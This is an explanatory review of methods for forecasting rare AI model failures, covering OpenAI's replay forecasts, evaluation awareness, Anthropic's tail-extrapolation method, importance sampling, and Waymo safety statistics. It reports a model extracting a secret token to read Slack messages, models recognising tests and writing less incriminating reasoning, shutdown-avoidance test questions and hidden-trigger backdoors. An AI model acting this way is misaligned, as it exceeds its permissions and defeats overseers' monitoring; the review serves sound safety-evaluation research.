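Misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week within a single deployment than they did from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also altering system prompts and other settings during those weeks. The team had sampled from a long period to get a broad mix of conversations, but now thinks the most recent ones might have been a better choice.

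### What the registration history shows

Researchers preregister a study by depositing their predictions and methods with an outside archive before they see the results, so that they can't change either to match the results. Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the outcomes.

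They then found two mistakes that had made the simulation look better against the other forecasts than it was. They had miscalculated the rates implied by Challenging Prompts, and correcting this made that rival forecast stronger. They had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous model's rate look like a worse predictor than it was.

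| Version of the comparison | Simulation against previous rate | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts filed before release | better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | better in 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Revised after release, outcomes unseen | better in 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | better in 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Mistakes corrected, outcomes known | better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | better in 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

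Each *p* is the chance of an average result at least this favourable if the two methods were equally good. In that case, each category's difference would be equally likely to favour either method. Nine categories give 512 possible combinations of signs, and 24 of them are at least as favourable to the simulation as the final result, so its *p* is 24/512, or 0.047.

That is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but the team says not to treat it as confirmatory, because it made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The first row matters most for a deployment decision because it covers the only forecasts that existed when OpenAI released the model. Those forecasts didn't clearly beat either alternative.

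The team deserves credit for making this public. Without the registration, readers would have seen only the last row, and without the corrections they would have seen a much stronger result that was partly wrong.

### Whether the model can tell it is a test

Replaying real conversations may also reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

The team gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. The model classified between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from each group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The ordinary tests were recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. The real conversations that the model mistook for tests mostly involved homework or people trying to see what the chatbot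 could do.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks about being in an alignment evaluation. These appeared in 26.8% of transcripts from tests for scheming, 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones.

In all of these simulations, GPT-5.2 continued conversations that it had begun. To forecast how often an unreleased model will misbehave, evaluators have to place it in another model's conversations, where it might detect that the earlier replies don't read like its own. This comparison can't show whether that happens.

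Later models more often show awareness of evaluation in their reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, using GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of the replays and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mixture of models. Some of the increase may come from the simulation, since another AI model had to invent the responses of tools that Astra could not safely use. But Sol worked on the same tasks with the same kind of simulator, so part of the difference between the two must come from Astra itself. OpenAI also found that reasoning about how the work would be graded or monitored, a related measure, was almost equally common in simulated and real traffic.

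Tests written from scratch are even easier for models to recognise. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its maximum setting. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the same high setting. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, but couldn't yet tell how much this affected Astra's actions.

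OpenAI checked whether its favourable result arose because the models suspected they were being tested. Across all the replayed tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, the reduction was about 57%. This suggests that stated suspicion doesn't explain the result, though the check can't rule out an effect from suspicion that a model didn't write down.

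### What a decision-maker has to accept

Someone who approves a release based on such a forecast assumes that the new model's users will resemble those in the sample and will use it in similar ways. The sample in the 2026 study left out business customers, software developers who reach the models through OpenAI's programming interface, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had declined to share data. People who choose temporary chats may well discuss more sensitive things than average. A more capable model can also attract new uses, and a new tool can make possible a kind of misbehaviour that no old conversation would provoke. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

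The graders also have to be reliable, and checking the forecast against real traffic doesn't show whether they are. The same grader labels the simulated and the real replies, so if it misses half the deceptive replies in both, the forecast can still match the measured outcome perfectly. Only a separate check of the grader, such as having people label a sample of replies, could reveal the problem. OpenAI had validated its graders earlier for use in system cards, but in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) it suspected that removing personal details from conversations was causing false alarms from the grader for fabricated facts.

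Several graders rely on the model's reasoning being legible. For instance, a statement counts as a fabricated fact only if the model's chain of thought indicates that the model believed it was untrue. A model that stopped writing down such beliefs would appear to improve. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than earlier models' reasoning did, and that Astra has more control over what it writes there. When OpenAI told models to write their reasoning in a particular style, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, for reasoning of similar length.

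Finally, the decision-maker accepts that the forecast leaves out rare catastrophes. The paper gives the example of a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it never appears in a simulation of one million is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^−0.1 ≈ 0.90

If a model fails once in every 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 90% chance of showing no failures, yet a billion real conversations would contain about 100. OpenAI could not expect its experiments to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. That limit hardly matters for a flaw such as excessive flattery, but one in 200,000 would be far too high a rate for help with a biological weapon, so a good forecast would be of little use in deciding whether to deploy the model. OpenAI recommends using the method alongside adversarial testing, and there are separate statistical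 methods for estimating very rare failures.

### A version for outsiders

Only the developer has its users' recent conversations. To test what outsiders could do without them, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

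Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When used to predict which of two models would do better on a given behaviour, WildChat gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though a difference of that size could be due to chance.

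An auditor could use this method to notice a large problem, or to question a company's figure that was wrong by a factor of ten, but it is too rough to check a claim that some behaviour had fallen by a third. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models unusually well, since its conversations were with the models behind ChatGPT, and nobody knows how well it would predict the behaviour of another company's models. To forecast anything before a release, the auditor would need the developer to grant access to the unreleased model.

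### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has published forecasts of this kind since GPT-5.4, at first as experimental estimates. In April 2026 it predicted that about 56 in 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break its harassment policy if no other safeguard intervened. It warned that some of its estimates had significant biases.

Nobody has properly checked those predictions. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, it said it had changed its simulation too much for a fair comparison with GPT-5.5's real rates to be feasible, and promised to prioritise such checks in future system cards. The July forecast for harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 in 100,000, less than a sixth of the April figure for GPT-5.5. Yet when OpenAI simulated both models with the new system, it found no significant difference in harassment, so most of the apparent fall probably came from the change in measurement. Freezing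 the grading procedure is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI had not kept the whole system fixed for long enough to learn whether its forecasts were right.

The July forecasts were more careful in other ways. OpenAI reran GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and found that the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, so the test environment had become fairly realistic for typical categories. OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad responses about mental health would fall by about 40%. It judged that the sexual content would still be rare enough to meet its safety bar, but gave no figure for that bar. Its test for real changes would also flag as many as one in ten unchanged categories by chance, and OpenAI did not correct for testing many categories at once.

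One forecast from July has some support from real use. Replays of employees' coding work suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of Sol. Staff use was easier to predict than public use would be, because some of the replayed work came from an early version of Sol that staff were already using.

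OpenAI does not publish a forecast with every release. *GPT-5.6* (2026), its card for an August update to ChatGPT, has no section on deployment simulation. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies had fallen from 0.967 to 0.901, but trials with real users showed no increase in bad responses. OpenAI released the update and promised to investigate the discrepancy, as it had with two earlier models. A forecast based on replaying a large sample of real conversations might have been useful as a third source of evidence.

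In September, OpenAI again forecast behaviour in its employees' coding work, this time for GPT-6 Astra. Across the 54,218 replayed tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. In one of Astra's flagged cases, a user had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret access token and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI advises against treating these figures as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, whose work differs from its staff's. In its account of the new forecasts, OpenAI does not report how accurate July's predictions for ChatGPT were.

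## Forecasting rare failures from a small number of tests

Replaying old conversations can only measure failures common enough to appear in the replay. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to forecast rarer failures before anyone has seen them. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

The method depends on the randomness in a chatbot's replies. A model may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and answer it once, so an evaluator who records one reply to each request will almost certainly see only refusals. If the evaluator instead measures the probability of a harmful reply to each request, they can compare the requests and check whether the highest probabilities follow a pattern.

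### From ten test queries to a forecast

Every query has a failure probability *p*, the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. (Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability.) They define three kinds of risk for a deployment of *n* queries:

- Worst-query risk is the largest *p* among the *n* queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose *p* exceeds some threshold, such as 50%.
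- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if users send each query once, which is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

All three depend heavily on the few queries with the highest *p*, and a small test will probably miss the worst of them. The aim is therefore to estimate *Q*(*n*), the value of *p* that only one query in *n* reaches. The evaluator first converts each *p* into a score,

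ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

which rises with *p* but, unlike *p*, has no upper limit. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The evaluator takes the ten highest scores in the test and fits a straight line to them:

ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

Here *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. At the score that one query in *n* reaches, *S* is 1/*n*, so ln *S* is −ln *n*. Solving for that score gives

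ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

and reversing the conversion gives the forecast, *Q*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*))).

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest of many independent measurements tends towards one of three standard shapes, much as the distribution of their average tends towards a bell curve. For one of the three, the Gumbel distribution, ln *S* is close to a straight line at high scores.

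The theory doesn't guarantee that chatbot failures follow the Gumbel shape. Jones and colleagues chose it partly by analogy with the training of language models, where errors fall in a regular way as developers add computing power. They suggest that searching through more queries for the worst one resembles further training. This analogy is a reason to try the line, but only experiments can show whether its forecasts are reliable.

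### From a thousand queries to a million

In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries and sees no failure. According to the fitted line, one query in 100 has a *p* of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a *p* of at least 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Because the line is straight in ψ, the exponent shrinks by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

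| Number of queries | Exponent | Forecast *p* for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.38 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.53 | 1 in 340 |

The formula gives the same result, with *a* at about −8.0 and *b* at about −27.9. Other queries add to the risk, bringing the chance of at least one failure in a million queries to about 3%. By comparison, the 3/*n* bound for 1,000 single replies with no failures allows up to 3,000 failures in a million, while the forecast is about 0.03. Part of this difference comes from the extra information in the measured probabilities, and the rest comes from assuming that the line stays straight.

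Extrapolation also magnifies small errors in the test results. Dividing the second probability by 2.5 would change the forecast for a million queries to 1 in 1,900, and multiplying it by 2.5 would change the forecast to 1 in 83. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this problem, but Jones and colleagues still found their forecasts sensitive to which queries were in the test.

### How accurate the forecasts were

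The main experiment used 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out the answer. The team used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. To save computing, it usually measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword without generating replies.

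The baseline fitted a bell curve to all the test scores and used its tail. The table gives each method's typical error as a factor, so 10 means ten times too high or too low.

| What the team forecast | Tail method | Bell-curve baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query for a harmful sentence | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a threshold for a harmful keyword | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence | 19 | 330 |
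| Worst system prompt for a misaligned answer | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The tail method did better in every row, but an error of 47 is large. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten. The paper also gives a lower figure, 72%, for its worst-query forecasts. If the 72% and the typical error of 47 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were typically off by a factor of more than 2,000.

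The tail method also made fewer underestimates, which are the more dangerous mistakes. Its worst-query forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

The last row of the table comes from an experiment on misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, and the team varied the system prompt instead of the question. The forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Some of these cases were easy because a system prompt in the test had already raised the probability of the misaligned answer above 50%. In the other cases, the method's error was 0.14 and the baseline's was 0.18, so the method's advantage was smaller where a developer would need it most. When the team averaged over sets of ten questions, the baseline's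 error was slightly smaller than the method's by this measure.

The most realistic test used real replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team drew 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The method's forecasts for the worst query were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with about 3 for assuming that deployment would bring nothing worse than the test. When the worst query's keyword rate passed 50% only after the test, the method predicted this 75% of the time. These results are encouraging, though a reply that contains a keyword may not contain usable instructions.

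No forecast in the paper covered more than a thousandfold increase in queries, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would be a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues argue that this requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. The extra distance on the plot is short, but that doesn't show that the line stays straight over it.

### Measuring very small probabilities

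The forecast requires a failure probability for each test query. Using the probability of one fixed sentence as a shortcut misses replies that give the same dangerous information in other words. Measuring the probability of any harmful reply takes much more computation. If a query fails once in 10,000 replies, an evaluator needs tens of thousands of replies to estimate the rate well.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to reduce the number of replies needed. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more often, then collect replies from the altered version. To correct for the alteration, they weight each harmful reply by the probability that the original model would write it divided by the probability that the altered one would. Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the altered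 model are harmful, and the original was 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimate for the original is then 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

On five openly available models, this method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary replies while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The results also show that testing one reply per request can miss most of the harmful requests a model would answer over many attempts. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests with its most likely reply, but answered 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts.

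Importance sampling could therefore supply better inputs for Jones and colleagues' forecasts. But it requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models, and a second model to judge which replies are harmful. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that do not reason at length. Some of their estimates are also too small to check. For one request, they estimated the chance of a harmful reply at 5 in a trillion, which 10,000 ordinary replies could not confirm.

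The altered model must also be able to fail in every way the original might. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that building such a model generally requires the knowledge of failures that the method is supposed to provide.

Researchers had first tried these ideas on much simpler problems. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) used tiny models with one, two or four layers. The researchers estimated how often random text would lead a model to produce one particular token (a word or part of a word). The true probabilities lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and measuring them took about 4.3 billion runs for each model and type of text. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

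Importance sampling did best. A second approach, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolates from it, did worse but beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in the second approach because importance sampling requires finding examples of the failure, and some failures may be almost impossible to find by searching.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that importance sampling often returns an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs. They criticise Wu and Hilton for adjusting their estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. In Parulekar and Liu's own experiments, the best method depended on whether underestimates or overestimates were considered worse. A method that tends to overestimate may therefore suit a safety review better than one that is more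 accurate on average.

Evaluators can also use stratified sampling. They divide queries into groups, test each group separately, and weight each group's failure rate by its share of real use. This lets them run most of their tests on dangerous topics without distorting the estimated overall failure rate, provided they know the groups and their shares.

A related technique breaks a rare failure into stages of increasing severity and multiplies the chances of passing from each stage to the next. If each of six stages has a 1 in 10 chance, the failure has a 1 in a million chance, but each stage is easy to measure. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied this to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 without needing their weights. Some estimates took as few as 200 queries. The failure they studied was excessively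 long replies to artificially generated prompts, and they warn that their probabilities do not estimate how often such replies occur in real use.

### When the untested tail is different

Will Schwarzer and Scott Niekum, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, examined the assumptions behind the Anthropic forecasts. The forecasts depend on the highest scores following a straight line and on the test being large enough to reach the part of the tail where they do.

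The first assumption is stronger than extreme value theory guarantees. If scores follow a bell curve, for instance, the distribution of their largest value tends towards the Gumbel shape, but the tail of the scores keeps curving downwards, so a straight line gives forecasts that are too high. Schwarzer and Niekum also applied four measures, including toxicity and reply length, to WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found that the shape of the tail varied greatly between measures and sample sizes.

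They also found that fitting a line to the ten highest scores inherently tends to overestimate the worst case, for almost any test size a developer would choose. This helps to explain why only 34% of the worst-query forecasts were too low. Without this tendency, the figure would have been higher, because the worst of *n* queries exceeds *Q*(*n*) about 63% of the time, even if the developer knows *Q*(*n*) exactly. The developer would have to read the line at about 20 million queries to find a level that the worst of a million queries would stay below with 95% confidence. In the example above, that changes the forecast from 1 in 340 to 1 in 56.

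The tendency to overestimate can disappear when the test misses a rare group of much more dangerous queries. Schwarzer and Niekum created this situation by telling a small language model to keep a password secret and mixing a few optimised attacks into a large set of ordinary ones. In one example, the line predicted that the most effective prompt would have a 35% chance of extracting the password, but the actual chance was 93%.

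A new kind of query could cause the same error in a real deployment. Suppose 1 in 10,000 queries uses a trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 queries would probably include no such query, so its ten highest scores would come from ordinary queries and give no sign of the trick.

Users who adapt make this more likely. Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers do not learn from the model's replies, but real attackers reword requests that nearly worked. Angell and colleagues had another AI model write 25 rewordings of each harmful request. The rewordings generally kept the request's meaning and were not designed to trick the model being tested. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the failure probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An attacker can also repeat a promising query. Sending the example's 1-in-340 query 1,000 times gives about a 95% chance of at least one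 success.

Angell and colleagues forecast the worst risk among unseen queries fairly accurately, but they randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into two halves. Most requests therefore appeared in both halves in different words, so this is a weak test of how accurate the forecast would be for new requests.

Failures caused by a hidden trigger are even harder to forecast. A model might behave well until it meets a particular phrase, or a sign that it is no longer being tested. Its failure probability would be close to zero for every test query and close to one for the trigger, with no intermediate values from which to extrapolate. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the failure rate over a range of inputs broad enough to give every possible input some chance of appearing. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* similarly proposes treating a team of testers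 as a process for generating inputs, and estimating the probability that this process finds a catastrophic one, even if it usually fails. So far, Wu and Hilton have tried their methods only on single-token outputs from tiny models.

A forecast also applies only to the model that the developer tested, and altering the model afterward requires a new one. Schwarzer and Niekum showed that further training can substantially change the tail. They trained models specifically to make failures easier to forecast, which reduced the squared forecasting error about 60-fold in the password experiment. But an early version of the training often made failures more predictable by making them more likely, so they had to block changes that raised the risk.

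Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only growth in the number of queries, not changes in their kind. They hope that past queries will resemble future ones for many risks, and suggest drawing test queries from previous use or a small trial release. They also propose continuing to measure the highest failure probabilities after release and updating the forecast. They add that a deliberate search for the worst query can miss dangerous queries or find ones too rare to matter.

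These are good answers for a risk that grows gradually as more people use a model. Monitoring could also detect a new trick in real traffic, though perhaps only after it had worked. With a hidden trigger, there might be no warning before the failure.

### What a developer could approve

Such a forecast is most useful as a reason for caution. If a test shows no failures but the line predicts that some query will soon cause a failure half the time, the developer can strengthen its safeguards before release or limit the release. In the example, the worst query would reach a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 after roughly 250,000 queries, so the developer could stop well before that point, test again and fit a new line.

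Forecasts can also help with decisions where a mistake would do little harm. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose which of two models should generate attacks within a fixed budget. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the better choice. When the better choice was at least 100 times more effective, they were right 79% of the time.

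The method cannot support a claim that billions of queries will produce no catastrophic failure. Its forecasts are typically off by a factor of 47, so if it forecasts a failure rate of 1 in a million, the true rate could easily be 1 in 20,000. That error was measured on far fewer than billions of queries, all written in the same way as the test set. An executive who approved a release on this basis would also have to assume that the test missed no rare group of queries and that attackers would not adapt.

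There appears to be no documented case of a developer using such a forecast to release, limit or withhold a model. Anthropic presents the method as a way for developers to act before deployment, but does not name any decision based on it. OpenAI's published forecasts use the replay method of Williams and colleagues, which does not extrapolate to rarer failures.

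## Self-driving cars and the miles needed to show they are safe

Makers of self-driving cars had to project rare failures from limited testing long before chatbot developers did. Their task is easier in some ways, because a mile is a clear unit of use, a crash is usually easy to recognise, and police records show how often human drivers crash.

In 2016 nearly all the evidence came from test drives with a trained person ready to take over. Google's self-driving project, which later became the company Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles and had 11 crashes, too few to compare with human rates of injury or death. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research institute RAND, calculated how many miles would be enough.

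### RAND's arithmetic

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock first supposed that a self-driving fleet causes no deaths at all. The reasoning behind the 3/*n* bound for chatbot conversations then gives the distance needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the fleet's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers:

*n* = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

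A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would still have only a 5% chance of passing, because it would average about three deaths over that distance.

Showing an improvement takes far more driving because it requires detecting a small difference between two death rates. If self-driving cars had 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, they would have about 43 deaths over 5 billion miles, compared with about 54 for human drivers. A count that averages 43 typically varies by its square root, six or seven, through chance alone. The gap of 11 is 1.645 times this variation, just enough for 95% confidence that the cars are safer.

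Even at 5 billion miles, the cars would fail the test half the time, since their count is as likely to be above 43 as below it. To give them an 80% chance of passing, Kalra and Paddock add 0.842 to the 1.645. If *h* is the human death rate and *c* is the cars' rate, the distance is

*n* = *c* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*h* − *c*))² ≈ 11 billion miles

As the two rates get closer, *n* rises steeply. An improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so they need much less driving:

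| What the company must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises calculations of this kind for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The error matters most when the cars are much safer than people. For an 80% reduction in deaths, the formula gives about 177 million miles, while an exact calculation gives about 580 million. Human drivers would have only about two deaths over the shorter distance, so even a record of no deaths could be luck.

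Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test driving before release, at least in terms of deaths. They recommended simulation, pilot programmes, and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars were in, whoever was at fault, with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

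| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published reductions. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated as if the human rates were exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

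Waymo's researchers published earlier comparisons in peer-reviewed journals. At 7.1 million miles, they found an 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues extended the work to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The distance has since grown to almost forty times the first 7.1 million miles, and the reduction in injury crashes has stayed near 80%, so extrapolating from those first miles would have been about right.

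The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers', or between 60% and 76% lower allowing for chance. The reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82% partly because IIHS included crashes without injuries. According to Collision Repair Mag, Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little, because human drivers would have only about two such crashes over the 555,000 miles IIHS could examine there.

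Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to say much about deaths. At the national rate RAND used, human driving over the same distance would result in about three deaths. Waymo accepts that the distance is too short for a comparison, so it counts deaths together with serious injuries. RAND's figure of 275 million miles also assumes no deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck them, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. RAND's test counts deaths regardless of fault, and a single death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

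Cars that have far fewer serious crashes will probably have fewer fatal ones too, but this is an extrapolation. Waymo supports it with simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations cover only the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers have, so they can't reveal a mistake that only a driverless car would make.

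### Is the comparison fair?

Waymo adjusts the human crash rates to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage records for human drivers are annual averages. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to improve how its cars handled construction sites. Its good record on city streets had not ruled out this problem.

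The human benchmark covers everyone who drives in those areas, including people who are drunk or distracted. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but as Waymo points out, there are no good figures for how many miles they drive. Even if they had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's rate would be about 64% lower than theirs. The age of people's cars seems to matter little. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which insurance claims for bodily injury were 92% less frequent than for all human drivers and 90% less frequent than for people in the newest cars.

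Researchers also have to count crashes the same way for self-driving cars and human drivers. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. A self-driving car company counts each of its cars that crashes, so researchers should compare its rate with 3.3. If they used 1.9 instead, a fleet as safe as human drivers would look more than 70% more dangerous.

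Waymo must report even minor crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, while people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to account for this. Without the adjustment, its cars would have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82% fewer. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rate for serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage there. But it counts an injury as serious only if it can obtain a police report that confirms it, which could overstate the advantage. Waymo has only three such crashes on record, so three more would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

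These doubts are all far too small to reverse the result for injuries. But nobody can make the same comparison for other companies, because they are required to report crashes but not miles driven, as Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) explains. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types at every company that files reports, though the mix doesn't show how often each company's cars crash.

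### Do old miles count for new software?

Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its software, because each version alone would have too few miles. The company uses a separate safety review to decide whether a new version is ready. The public record therefore describes an average of past versions, not the new version being considered for deployment.

Real use would reveal some faults quickly. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so a new version might cover 16 million in a month. Human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes over that distance, compared with Waymo's average of about 11. A version no better than human drivers would therefore be easy to detect. But human drivers would have only about 0.2 deaths in 16 million miles, so a month without any would be almost no evidence about the new version's death rate.

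In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) propose using a method called conservative Bayesian inference to combine mileage with other evidence. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor first states how likely each possible failure rate is, then updates those probabilities as results come in. When failures are very rare, the answer depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and the assessor may have no good reason for most of them. Zhao and colleagues ask only for beliefs the assessor can defend, then use the least favourable probabilities that fit those beliefs.

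Suppose engineers have checked a car's emergency-stop system and are 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. The least favourable possibility is that otherwise it is only just worse than a human driver, because that would be hardest to detect. The odds on the safe car are then 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Driving without a death must therefore multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. Over *n* miles it multiplies them by about e^((*h* − *g*)*n*), where *h* is the human death rate and *g*, the engineers' goal, is a hundredth of it. So

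*n* = ln(19/9) / (*h* − *g*) ≈ 0.747 / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

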